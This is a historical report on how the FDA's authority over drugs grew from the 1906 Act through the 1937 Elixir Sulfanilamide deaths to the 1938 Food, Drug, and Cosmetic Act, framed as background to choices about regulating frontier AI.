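# Strengthening an existing agency after disaster: the FDA in 1938 and 1962, and the choice for AI

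## What could the FDA do about a dangerous drug before 1938?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the United States agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. Before 1938, it could do little about a dangerous drug. It gained most of its current authority over medicines in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1938, a year after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, Congress required makers of new drugs to submit evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked. Both times, Congress gave the new powers to the existing agency. American lawmakers now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can give new powers to an existing body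 or create a new one.

### From laboratory to regulator

The FDA grew out of the Bureau of Chemistry, a laboratory in the Department of Agriculture. Around 1900 the Bureau had no general food and drug law to enforce, because Congress kept failing to pass one. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) traces the deadlock to rival interests: dairy farmers wanted rules that would hurt margarine, distillers of straight whiskey wanted rules that would hurt blends, and state officials distrusted federal ones. In 1905 and 1906, Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpacking houses, and a series of magazine exposés angered the public enough that Congress passed a bill.

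The U.S. Congress's *Pure food act* (1906), better known as the Food and Drugs Act, assigned the testing of samples to the Bureau of Chemistry and the prosecution of offenders to federal district attorneys, without creating a new agency. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau and had campaigned for the law, expected his chemists to find violations and explain them to manufacturers, who would then correct them. He wanted no federal inspectors, but Congress provided some anyway, without the police powers that most state inspectors had. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the Bureau sent the first inspectors out with mesh shopping bags to collect samples.

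In 1927 the regulatory half of the Bureau became the Food, Drug and Insecticide Administration, which was renamed the Food and Drug Administration in 1930. The law it enforced stayed almost the same throughout.

### What the 1906 Act made illegal

The Act barred from interstate trade any drug that was "adulterated" or "misbranded". Both words had narrow meanings.

Adulteration concerned strength and purity. Two reference books, the *United States Pharmacopoeia* and the *National Formulary*, set standards for common medicines. A drug sold under a name in either book was adulterated if it departed from the book's standard, unless the container plainly stated the drug's actual standard. A company could therefore sell a tincture at half the official strength if the bottle gave the true strength. A drug that appeared in neither book only had to meet the strength and purity its maker claimed.

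A drug was misbranded if its label made a false or misleading statement about the drug or its ingredients, if it imitated another drug or used another drug's name, or if someone had swapped the contents of the package. The label also had to declare the amount of alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin and a few other listed substances, but the maker could leave off any other ingredient, including poisons.

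The government enforced the Act through the courts. When the Bureau's chemists found a violation in a sample, the Secretary of Agriculture notified the party it came from, offered a hearing, and then certified the facts to the local district attorney, who had to prosecute without delay. A first conviction for shipping a drug that violated the Act across state lines carried a fine of up to $200. Later convictions carried a fine of up to $300, up to a year in prison, or both. The government could also file a suit, called a libel, against the goods themselves in the federal district where they were located. If no one claimed the goods, the court condemned them and ordered them destroyed or sold. If the maker claimed them, either side could demand a jury, and the government had to prove its case.

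The burden of proof thus lay entirely on the government, and the maker did not need to have tested anything. The food side of the Act shows most clearly how heavy that burden could be. Officials spent years trying to keep fruit with residues of lead and arsenic spray off the market. David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* describes how hard it was to persuade jurors that a seemingly infinitesimal amount of poison endangered anyone's health. Cavers was a law professor who helped draft the first bill to replace the 1906 Act, and he admitted to being a biased judge of the campaign. But the text of the 1906 Act supports his account of what it allowed.

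Officials actively enforced the Act. President Taft (1911) told Congress in his *Message to the Congress Concerning the Pure Food and Drugs Act* that by June 1911 they had prepared more than 2,000 criminal cases over food and drugs and seized more than 700 shipments. Over 800 of the cases had already ended in the government's favour. Junod judges the law's first decade a success by almost any measure, since it forced sellers to compete more honestly and gave buyers some confidence in what they bought.

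The Act did not ban drugs for being dangerous. Under its rules for food, an added poisonous ingredient that might injure health made a food adulterated. Cavers points out that Congress could not simply copy that clause for drugs, because many useful medicines are poisonous in the wrong dose, but Congress wrote no substitute. A drug could be lethal at the dose on the label and still be legal, provided that it met its own stated strength and the label did not misstate what it was.

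By the early 1930s the FDA had a collection of products that showed the limits of the law. *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's online history, lists several, all of them legal at the time. One was Radithor, a tonic containing radium, which killed its users slowly and painfully. Another was Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that injured women's eyes and left at least one woman permanently blind. The 1906 Act covered substances meant to cure, relieve or prevent disease, so it did not apply to Lash-Lure or other cosmetics, nor to mechanical devices or slimming remedies.

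### False cures and the problem of intent

A useless medicine can also kill if a sick person takes it instead of treatment that works. For the first few years, officials interpreted the ban on false labels to cover false promises of cure, and most of the trade accepted this. Nearly 100 prosecutions on that basis ended in guilty pleas and fines.

O. A. Johnson shipped bottles and packages from Missouri under names such as "Cancerine", as parts of what he called a mild combination treatment for cancer. His labels also told buyers that the Food and Drugs Act guaranteed the contents. The indictment alleged that he knew his claims were false, and the justices assumed for the appeal that the labels were false or at least misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for him in *United States v. Johnson* (1911). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the Act covered only false statements about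 a drug's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity.

Holmes argued mostly from the Act's wording. The kinds of misbranding it listed (a false place of origin, a borrowed name, swapped contents, an undeclared narcotic) all concerned what was in the package. The Act punished misbranding even when the shipper didn't intend to deceive, which seemed fair for a mistake about contents but harsh for what Holmes called "mistaken praise". Congress had also left it to a bureau of chemists to find misbranding, and chemists could identify an ingredient but had no special competence to judge whether it cured cancer. The government had argued that cure-all claims were the great abuse of the patent-medicine trade, and that Congress had rejected a substitute bill whose backers preferred it because it didn't cover them. Three justices, including Charles Evans Hughes, dissented.

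The ruling ended more than 150 pending cases, which Taft said involved some of the rankest frauds in the country's experience. He asked Congress for an emergency amendment covering only statements that the seller knew to be false, because he thought any attempt to punish mere opinion would fail in court. Congress followed this approach in August 1912 when it passed the Sherley Amendment, a single paragraph that made a drug misbranded if a claim about its curative effect was "false and fraudulent".

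The word "fraudulent" made the amendment hard to enforce, because a prosecutor had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. When the maker of a supposed tuberculosis cure called Eckman's Alterative challenged the amendment, Hughes, now writing for the Court in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), upheld it, reading the charge against the company as one of actual intent to deceive. The government won the case, but the test protected anyone who sincerely believed in a useless remedy. Cavers calls this a licence for the ignorant vendor. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), a study for Congress's research service, also concludes that the amendment did little to repair the gap because fraud was so hard to prove.

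Even a successful case could take years and achieve little, as the government's action against "B. & M." shows. The product began as a horse liniment and was later sold as a remedy for almost every human illness, including tuberculosis. The government tried to condemn cartons shipped from Massachusetts as both adulterated and misbranded (Chesnut 1932, the federal court opinion in *United States v. 17 Bottles, Etc.*). The FDA's notice *Misbranding and alleged adulteration of B. & M.* reports that the court threw out the adulteration charge, along with a complaint about claims of strength in an enclosed booklet, and sent the rest of the misbranding charge to a jury. The government got the tuberculosis claims removed from the label, but by Cavers's account the whole effort took ten years and $75,000.

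The FDA did not always win a conviction. Banbar, an extract of a harmless weed called horsetail, was sold as a treatment for diabetes when insulin was already available. A diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The FDA prosecuted its producer under the Sherley Amendment, but the producer was acquitted.

The FDA's authority did not extend beyond the package, so sellers who lost in court could make their claims elsewhere. After at least 13 unsuccessful court appearances, the proprietor of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt, took the medical claims off the box and instead claimed on the radio that the product helped with rheumatism, high blood pressure and liver trouble. The new label, which described a natural combination of minerals with nothing added, was legal.

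### Three kinds of rule, and two places to put them

Cavers described the FDA of this period as a policing organisation that acted after the event. There are two stricter ways to control a dangerous product, and the rest of this history depends on the differences between them. Suppose a company has developed a new sleeping powder that, unknown to anyone, will destroy the livers of some people who take it.

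If the regulator can act only after a drug goes on sale, the company may ship the powder as soon as it has filled the bottles. The regulator hears of the problem when doctors start reporting deaths. Its officers must then find the stock, identify an offence and prove it in court. Under the 1906 Act, selling a dangerous drug might not be an offence if the label was truthful.

Under premarket notification, a company files its evidence with the regulator and may start selling after a set period, say sixty days, unless the regulator objects. An examiner who notices that nobody tested a powder's effect on the liver can block the sale before anyone falls ill. But if the examiner doesn't notice in time, perhaps because nobody has read the file, the company can start selling the powder on the sixty-first day.

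Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a drug until the regulator approves it, so a delay in reviewing the file keeps the drug off the market instead of leaving it on sale. This better protects patients from bad drugs, but it also makes them wait longer for good ones when the regulator is slow, understaffed or overcautious.

In 1938 Congress required makers to notify the FDA before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it required them to get the FDA's approval. Under the 1938 rule, as Lehnhard describes it, a maker could sell the drug unless the FDA issued an order against it within the time allowed. Accounts of the period often blur this distinction, and the FDA's own history less exactly calls the 1938 rule "pre-market approval".

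In this report, *strengthening* means giving an existing agency new legal powers, duties or money. *Agency creation* means founding a new public body by statute to regulate a risk, as Congress did in 1914 when it set up the Federal Trade Commission to police unfair competition. Either kind of body can hold any of the three kinds of power. For example, a new commission might have only the right to sue after harm is done, while an existing bureau might receive a veto over sales.

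The FDA itself grew out of an existing chemistry laboratory that Congress strengthened. Congress made the laboratory responsible for enforcing the 1906 Act, and in 1912 it slightly expanded the list of offences. Neither law let officials stop a drug before its first sale, and they still lacked that power when Elixir Sulfanilamide reached pharmacies in 1937.

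## What happened when Elixir Sulfanilamide was sold?

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections. Buratovich (2022), in *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, traces American enthusiasm for the drug to November 1936, when it cured President Franklin Roosevelt's son of a serious throat and sinus infection. Nobody held a patent on it, so several American companies began selling it in 1937, mainly as tablets and powder. These tasted unpleasant, and children often refused them.

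In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide. The drug does not dissolve easily, but the company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a clear, odourless industrial solvent. He sweetened the mixture with raspberry extract and saccharin. The company's control laboratory checked it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and found it satisfactory (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The medicine was about 72 per cent diethylene glycol by volume.

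The first shipments left on 4 September. The company sent out 633 commercial lots and 671 samples for doctors, about 240 gallons in all, and the labels named no ingredient except sulfanilamide. Drug makers could voluntarily submit their products for examination by the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry of the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors. Geiling, who wrote about the poisonings in the AMA's journal, notes that Massengill never submitted the elixir to this council and that the FDA did not know what was in it. The FDA had surveyed the makers of sulfanilamide that summer, after medical journals warned that the drug itself might be toxic. AIHP, an institute for the history of pharmacy, says that officials drafted a plan for regulating the drug but didn't put the plan into effect in time.

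### The first deaths

Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Patients stopped passing urine and suffered severe abdominal pain, vomiting, stupor and convulsions. Doctors had no antidote. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. In Akron, Ohio, a doctor prescribed the elixir to a six-year-old girl with scarlet fever because she disliked the pills.

*1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, US Deadly Events' compilation of case records and press reports, lists the earliest death as that of a 22-year-old man in Clayton, Alabama, on 24 September. But the warning came from Tulsa, Oklahoma, where several patients, mostly children, died within days of each other. On 11 October the president of the county medical society telegraphed the AMA to report six deaths from kidney failure and ask what the elixir contained. The AMA had never heard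 of it. By then, according to the dates in the compilation, about 40 people in nine states had died.

The AMA wired the company for the formula. Appalachian History's *My chemists and I deeply regret the fatal results* (2019) reports that the owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, supplied it but asked the AMA to keep it confidential, and suggested that patients might have mixed the elixir with other drugs. He and Watkins admitted that they had not tested the elixir for toxicity. Watkins swallowed small amounts of the elixir and the solvent to show his confidence in the product, and noticed no ill effects.

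The AMA's laboratory soon identified diethylene glycol as the likely poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. Its chemists then ran an experiment to separate the possible causes, which *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, summarises. They tested four preparations on rats, rabbits and dogs:

- pure diethylene glycol
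- pure sulfanilamide
- Massengill's elixir
- a copy of the elixir that the chemists mixed themselves from pure ingredients

The researchers tested the pure drug to see whether sulfanilamide was the poison, and the copy of the elixir to see whether something had gone wrong in Massengill's factory. They concluded that the solvent, in the doses patients had taken, had caused the deaths and that sulfanilamide had played no appreciable part.

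### How the FDA recovered the elixir

The FDA heard of the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York. An inspector from its Kansas City office confirmed that eight children and one adult had died after taking the elixir, and the agency sent inspectors to Massengill's headquarters and branch offices. They found that the company had already started a recall. According to Buratovich, it had sent about 1,100 telegrams on 15 October asking salesmen, druggists and doctors to return their stock, but the telegrams did not mention that the product was poisonous. The FDA insisted on a second round of telegrams, which included the warning "Product may be dangerous to life."

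The agency then assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local health officers joined them. They started with the company's shipping records and traced the drug through wholesalers and drugstores to individual patients, checking 20,000 sales slips at one business alone. They also had to question Massengill's 200 salesmen, who had carried samples. Finding one took four days because the forwarding addresses left at a Washington hotel belonged to another man with the same name. A salesman in Texas told them where his samples had gone only after state authorities jailed him.

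The last and hardest step was tracing the elixir from drugstores to patients. Some druggists had sold it without a prescription to strangers. In East St. Louis, Illinois, pharmacists had filled 49 prescriptions, some of which identified the patient only by a note such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In small towns, agents stood in the street and asked passers-by if they recognised the names on prescriptions. One woman told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle. When he pressed her, she said she had thrown it out of a window, and he found it unbroken in the alley with enough elixir left to kill a child.

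Many doctors helped, and one postponed his wedding to look for a three-year-old patient whose family had moved into the mountains. Others hid what they had done. A doctor in South Carolina said that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, though four of his patients had. An inspector heard in town that the doctor's account was false and traced the sister of a lumber-mill worker who had died. She led him to her brother's grave, where the family had followed local custom and left his medicines, including a bottle of elixir with the doctor's label.

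The searchers had recovered 228 of the 240 gallons by the end of October, and they eventually recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint. Less than six gallons had therefore killed about a hundred people. At the same rate, the recovered stock could have killed around 4,000 more. That is an upper limit, since the public warnings would have stopped many people from taking it. Ballentine was an FDA staff writer and portrays the agency favorably, but Cavers, writing soon after the event, also reports that the FDA recovered almost all of the stock.

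### The charge that made the seizures possible

The FDA could not seize the elixir for being poisonous. It made 25 seizures under federal law, all for misbranding, because an "elixir" was by definition an alcoholic solution and this product contained no alcohol. Ballentine argues that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have brought a charge or legally recovered the product, and many more people would probably have died.

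The legal part of this argument is sound. Cavers also describes the name as the only basis for the FDA's intervention, and the company had been free to leave diethylene glycol off the label. The claim about additional deaths is harder to judge. The company had begun its recall before the inspectors arrived, the AMA had warned the public, and state officers had powers of their own, which they used against the salesman in Texas, so some of the stock would have come back anyway. But the company's first telegrams gave druggists no reason to hurry, and without a federal charge the FDA would have had much less leverage to demand stronger ones.

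Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained publicly that the law obliged him to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He was campaigning for a new law and used the case to support it. He also pointed out that other drugs were still injuring people. Dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, and cinchophen, a common remedy for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage.

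### Why the death counts differ

Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace, whose department included the FDA, reported to Congress in November 1937 that the elixir had killed 73 people and that another 20 deaths were uncertain. Other early counts were similar, with 71 deaths up to 6 November in the Canadian editorial, about 75 in Poe and Witt's *Toxicity of Sulfanilamide and Diethylene Glycol*, and at least 76 in Geiling. Later historians, including Wax (1995) in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, usually give 105, which The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides into 71 adults and 34 children. Some accounts give 107.

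The early death counts were lower partly because investigators had not yet found every case, and some doctors were hiding theirs. The counts also left out patients who might have died of something else. Everyone who took the elixir was already ill, some with infections that could kill, and many survived. According to Buratovich, the last victim died on 31 October, before the Secretary's report, so later deaths cannot explain the difference.

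The case records in US Deadly Events show how hard some of these judgments were. A five-year-old girl in Goree, Texas, died after taking two ounces for a throat infection, but her doctors recorded the cause as trench mouth and a bloodstream infection, and her younger sister took four ounces and lived. A 53-year-old woman in East St. Louis had a prescription for four ounces, but her death certificate did not mention the elixir and implied that she had undergone surgery. In Florida, two doctors disagreed about whether the elixir had killed a four-year-old boy. The doctor who thought it had not caused the death had supplied it, and he had falsely told an inspector that he had returned his whole stock. The compilation's state figures add up to between 98 and 106 deaths, with the most in Mississippi, so a total of about 105 is reasonable.

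### What a test would have found

Cavers and Ballentine agree that either animal tests or a search of the published literature would have revealed the danger. Other laboratories had already reported that diethylene glycol poisoned animals, and the FDA had advised against using glycols in food. Watkins apparently knew none of this. The animal tests could have been simple. After the deaths, Poe and Witt, two chemists at the University of Colorado, tested the drug and the solvent separately on white rats about four weeks old.

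Testing before sale would easily have revealed the elixir's danger, because the solvent made up most of the bottle, was poisonous at the prescribed dose, and injured patients within days or weeks. The same tests could miss harm that affects one user in ten thousand or takes years to appear.

A careless test could have missed even this danger. The Canadian editorial describes diethylene glycol as a cumulative poison, meaning its harm builds up over repeated doses. Watkins tested small amounts on himself, one healthy adult, and the result wrongly suggested that the elixir was safe. His test might have satisfied a law that required companies to test their drugs but gave no one the power to reject a poor test.

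### The company's defence and its penalty

Massengill expressed regret but denied any fault. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he said in a statement that the Associated Press carried on 23 October. He argued that his company had met a legitimate demand from doctors and made no manufacturing error, and that nobody could have foreseen the result. He also suggested that sulfanilamide was to blame, since its "many bad effects" were now appearing. The company's longer defence in December, summarised by AIHP, cited an unnamed body of scientists who thought that chemists and pharmacologists would probably never determine exactly what had happened.

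He was probably right about the manufacturing. Geiling reports that the AMA's analysis found no contaminants, so the factory seems to have followed a formula that was itself lethal. The rest of the defence fails because the AMA's animal experiments had ruled out sulfanilamide as the cause of the deaths before the company issued its December statement, and published research on diethylene glycol had made the deaths foreseeable.

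The government prosecuted Massengill personally. The official notice of the judgment, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, lists both adulteration and mislabelling, although many accounts say that mislabelling was the only charge. Neither charge concerned the drug's danger. The court threw out some of the counts, and Massengill pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $16,800. TIME's *Medicine* (1938) and many later accounts give only this sum, but the National Library of Medicine also holds a second notice, which records another guilty plea and a fine of $9,300. The fines total $26,100, which is $150 for each of the 174 counts that Buratovich reports and about $250 for each person who died.

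The victims' families had collected over $150,000 in damages from the company by October 1938, according to TIME, and Buratovich puts the eventual total at more than half a million dollars. The company still refused to admit liability. Watkins took his own life in January 1939.

### What the Secretary asked Congress to do

Both houses of Congress had asked for an account of the deaths, and Wallace ended his report with recommendations. He wanted new drugs to need a licence, so that companies could not sell them generally until experiments and clinical tests had shown them to be safe. He also asked Congress to ban drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed, to require proper directions and warnings on labels, and to make companies disclose all ingredients.

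Disclosure would have put diethylene glycol on the label, where a well-read doctor might have noticed it. The ban would have let the FDA seize the elixir whatever its name, but only once someone knew it was dangerous. Of these measures, only a licence could have kept the elixir in Bristol until somebody had tested it.

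## How did the deaths change a bill already before Congress?

When Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale in September 1937, Congress had spent more than four years on a bill to replace the 1906 Act. The Senate had passed a version twice and the House once, but they had never agreed on a text. None of the versions required anyone to examine a drug before its first sale. After the deaths, Congress added that requirement, and the whole bill became law in June 1938.

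### The bill of 1933

Cavers, who helped write the first bill, credits Rexford Tugwell with starting the campaign. Tugwell became Assistant Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, when a best-selling book, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, was showing readers how little the 1906 Act protected them. He knew Arthur Kallet and Frederick Schlink, who wrote the book. He asked Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, whether the law was as weak as its critics said. Campbell said it was, and President Roosevelt agreed to a revision. In late March, a group of FDA officials, department lawyers and outside advisers began drafting a bill that kept the existing agency and changed the law it enforced.

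Their bill would have extended the law to cosmetics and advertising, and banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed. It treated a label or advertisement as false if it created a misleading impression, so prosecutors would no longer have had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Under another section, an advertisement was false if it told the public that a drug had an effect on any of 36 named diseases.

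In late April the drafters asked representatives of the drug and food trades how they would change the law, but did not show them any text. Cavers later thought this haste had aroused a suspicion that never fully went away. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees in Congress declined to take the finished draft, but Royal Copeland, a senator and physician who had once run New York City's health department, agreed to sponsor it. He introduced it as S. 1944 on 12 June 1933, and later admitted he had not read all of it.

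Drug makers attacked the "Tugwell Bill" in their trade journals and meetings. Opponents warned that the Secretary of Agriculture would become a "Czar" over their industries and that Americans would lose the right to treat themselves. A writer in *Good Housekeeping* imagined people needing a prescription for aspirin, then conceded, "No, the bill does not say that, but such things are possible".

The bill's natural supporters were divided. Women's organisations worked hard for it, but the AMA sent no witness to the first hearings in December 1933 and complained in writing about the Secretary's power to make rules. Consumers Research, a militant consumer group, attacked the bill as too weak. Its representative also wanted Copeland removed as chairman of the hearings because he gave health talks on a radio programme that advertised yeast. Cavers, who worked with Copeland, did not believe Copeland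 was trying to sabotage his own bill.

Copeland kept revising the text to win over opponents. He introduced S. 2000 in January 1934 and replaced it with S. 2800 a few weeks later. The new version dropped a plan for government quality grades on food, which magazine publishers had opposed because they depended on brand advertising. The Senate debated S. 2800 for an hour in May and went no further. In January 1935 Copeland tried again with S. 5. Roosevelt sent Congress a message supporting it that March, but he never gave it the priority he gave his economic programme. By then opponents had settled on three targets: the FDA's power to seize goods, the legal force of the Secretary's regulations, and the transfer of advertising to the FDA.

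### How many shipments could the FDA seize?

Under the 1906 Act, the FDA could seize the same product in many places at once. It did so when it thought a product was dangerous or grossly fraudulent, partly to discourage shops from stocking it. A maker who thought the product was legal then had to defend it in several federal courts, often far from home.

The Proprietary Association, which represented the leading makers of packaged medicines, led the drive to restrict these "multiple seizures". Its backers included Vick Chemical of North Carolina and Lambert Pharmacal, the Missouri maker of Listerine. Senators Josiah Bailey of North Carolina and Bennett Clark of Missouri championed the companies' cause.

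In April 1935 Bailey proposed letting the FDA seize a misbranded product only once before winning its case, unless the Secretary showed that the misbranding made the product "imminently dangerous to health". He also proposed moving dangerous drugs from the definition of adulteration to that of misbranding, so that the limit would cover them too. Copeland alone argued against the amendments, and the Senate adopted them by 44 votes to 29. Another amendment let the maker move the trial to its home district, where its neighbours rather than its customers would sit on the jury.

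Few packaged medicines were poisonous enough to meet Bailey's exception. Cavers imagined a new influenza epidemic in which companies sold laxatives and painkillers as treatments for flu and pneumonia. The FDA could have seized only one shipment of each product before waiting months for a judgment, and the epidemic would have passed by then. Elixir Sulfanilamide would probably have met the exception, since it was killing people within days. But the FDA would have had to show this before making a second seizure, while bottles were still in people's homes. Under the old law, it made 25 seizures without having to prove any danger.

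The Senate passed the amended S. 5 in May 1935, and later versions gradually loosened the limit. The final Act allowed multiple seizures of a misbranded product if the government had already won a case against it. It also allowed them if the Secretary had probable cause to believe that the product was dangerous, or that its labelling was fraudulent or misleading enough to harm buyers. Cavers thought these exceptions made the limit harmless.

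### What could a court do to a regulation?

The argument over regulations was mostly about lead and arsenic residues on apples. Under the 1906 Act, the FDA's limits on these residues did not bind a court, so officials had to argue to a jury that each contested shipment was dangerous. The new bills would have given the Secretary's limits the force of law, so officials would only have had to prove that the fruit exceeded them. The grower's only remaining defence would have been to challenge the regulation itself.

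Tugwell had alarmed the growers in the spring of 1933 by lowering the limit for lead arsenate. Secretary Wallace soon raised it to 0.02 grain per pound, but the International Apple Association spent the next five years trying to widen the courts' power over such decisions. According to *§2.3 Act of 1938*, a chapter in a legal reference work, S. 2000 already let federal district courts block a regulation that was unreasonable, arbitrary or contrary to law if it would cause the challenger substantial damage.

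The growers wanted judges to reconsider the facts as well. Under the usual rule, a court accepted a department's findings of fact if adequate evidence supported them. Under the growers' proposal, a district judge who disagreed with the government's experts about a safe amount of lead on fruit could have substituted his own figure. Judges would have had the same power over the other binding regulations under the Act.

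### Who would police advertising?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already had jurisdiction over false advertising, which it treated as an unfair method of competition. S. 1944 would have given the FDA control over advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. With authority split between the two agencies, a company such as the seller of Crazy Water Crystals could take a claim off its box and broadcast it on the radio.

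Cavers thought the FTC had little power to deter false claims. It could order an advertiser to stop and, if the advertiser disobeyed, ask a court for another order to stop, but there was no penalty for the original false claim. The FTC also had no scientific staff comparable to the FDA's, and it had often left alone advertising claims that the FDA had already forced off the labels of the same products. In 1931 the Supreme Court had made the FTC's task harder by requiring it to show that a false advertisement injured competition.

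James Hoge, the Proprietary Association's lawyer, reports in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that the FTC examined more than two million newspaper, magazine and radio advertisements in the four years to June 1938. In the last of those years, nearly a third of its work concerned drugs and supposed remedies. These figures do not show that advertisers became more truthful.

As Copeland softened the advertising clauses, more of the large advertisers and publishers came to prefer the FDA to the FTC, because they thought it would deal better with the worst offenders. Cavers suspected that the dispute might have faded if the FTC had not fought for its own jurisdiction. At a Senate hearing in 1934, Ewin Davis, an FTC commissioner and former congressman, denied opposing the bill, then proposed amendments that would have sent false-advertising cases to the FTC.

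The dispute over advertising killed the bill in June 1936. The House passed its version of S. 5 on 19 June by 151 votes to 27, after forty minutes of debate, and left advertising entirely to the FTC. Negotiators from the two chambers settled most of their other differences but could not agree on advertising. Copeland hurriedly wrote a compromise that gave the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health, and the Senate accepted it.

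The House took up the compromise late the next evening. Representative McReynolds of Tennessee asked members whether they wanted to hand enforcement to Tugwell or leave it with Davis and their other former colleagues at the FTC. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, argued for the compromise and complained that the FTC's members had lobbied harder on the bill than anyone he had seen in 23 years in Congress. The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

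### The new-drug clause

Copeland introduced a new bill, again numbered S. 5, in January 1937, and the Senate passed it on 9 March. The House had still not voted on it when the elixir began to kill people that autumn.

Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already enacted one of these bills, including the original S. 1944. All of them banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed, but officials could have enforced the ban only after learning of the danger. Such a law might have made the company more careful, but it would not have required the company to test the elixir or show anyone its formula before shipping it.

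Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073, in the short session of Congress at the end of 1937. Under the bill, a maker could sell a drug as before if it was "generally recognized as safe for use" under the conditions on its label. The maker could not ship any other drug across state lines until the Secretary had issued a notice finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The elixir could not have qualified as generally recognized as safe, because it was a new mixture that no outside expert had studied. Massengill would have had to satisfy the Secretary before shipping any of it.

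Virgil Chapman, a Kentucky representative who had led the House hearings on S. 5, introduced a similar but more complete bill, H.R. 9341. The House committee put Chapman's text into S. 5 with minor changes, and it became the new-drug section of the final Act. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938, but the House did not need it once S. 5 had its own new-drug section.

Copeland's bill required premarket approval, but the enacted law required only premarket notification. The weaker rule probably came from Chapman's bill, because the committee made only minor changes to that bill.

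### The old disputes after the deaths

The House still did not trust the FDA to regulate advertising, even after the recall of the elixir had shown the country what the agency could do in an emergency. Clarence Lea of California, who chaired the House committee holding S. 5, wanted to give the FTC control of this advertising before the bill reached a vote. He added provisions on food, drug and cosmetic advertising to a Senate bill by Burton Wheeler of Montana that gave the FTC wider powers over all kinds of trade.

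The House debated Lea's version on 12 January 1938, less than three months after the last deaths. Three members of his committee had opposed leaving the regulation of advertising to the FTC. After losing that argument, they tried to add civil penalties of up to $3,000 for false advertisements, or $5,000 if the product was harmful to health. Lea had consulted the FTC, which did not want the penalties. "This is not the practical way to deal with business men," he told the House. Members rejected the penalties and passed the bill by 107 votes to 10.

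Copeland told the Senate in March that the bill's hidden purpose was to keep the FDA from regulating advertising, but he admitted that the House would never agree to transfer that authority to the agency. The Senate accepted the bill, and Roosevelt signed it later that month as the Wheeler-Lea Act.

The Act did strengthen the FTC, which no longer had to prove that a false advertisement injured competition and could ask a court to suspend an advertisement while a case was pending. The FTC's orders became final after a set time, and violating a final order carried a penalty of up to $5,000, according to Hoge. But an advertiser faced criminal charges for a first offence only if the product could injure health when used as advertised, or if the government could prove an intent to deceive. The second condition left advertising cases with the same problem of proving intent that had weakened the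 Sherley Amendment.

The apple growers also continued their campaign. In April 1938 the House committee reported S. 5 with Chapman's new-drug clause and a new way to challenge regulations. Anyone affected could sue in a federal district court within 90 days, and the court could take additional evidence if the challenger had a good reason for not presenting it earlier. Cavers points out that any one of more than 80 such courts could have stopped a regulation nationwide for months or years.

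Six committee members objected, and they printed a letter in which Wallace said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept S. 5 with that provision. Five months earlier, he had reported to Congress on the elixir and asked for licences for new drugs. He may have been risking less than it seemed, because the new-drug rule was also before Congress as a separate bill, S. 3073, which could still have passed if S. 5 had failed.

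The House kept the court provision anyway and passed S. 5 on 1 June. Negotiators then revised the provision enough to meet most of the objections and dropped the Senate's advertising clauses, which the Wheeler-Lea Act had made unnecessary. The Senate approved the revised bill on 10 June and the House on 13 June, after last protests from members with apple growers in their districts. Copeland died four days later of a condition that overwork had made acute. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

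### How much of the law did the deaths cause?

In many accounts of the Act, the disaster forced Congress to pass it. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this kind of explanation a "tragedy narrative". In Lawrence Rothenberg's version, which they quote, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an uncontrolled market, the public becomes angry, and elected officials respond with regulation. This explanation competes with capture theory, which explains regulation by the influence of the industries it covers. Carpenter and Sin note that writers have applied the tragedy narrative to events as different as Upton Sinclair's novel, the sudden gas leak at Bhopal, and the slow accumulation of birth defects from thalidomide.

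Junod gives a partly similar account of 1938, in which a drug crisis pushed the bill through. She also stresses the public support that women's groups had organised, and thinks it hard to say whether the law would have passed without that support. Ballentine, writing for the FDA in 1981, claims more modestly that Congress had resolved most of the arguments by 1937 but had stalled, and that the deaths "hastened final enactment". The dates support the claim about the deaths better than the claim that most arguments were resolved, since the fights over advertising and the courts continued well into 1938.

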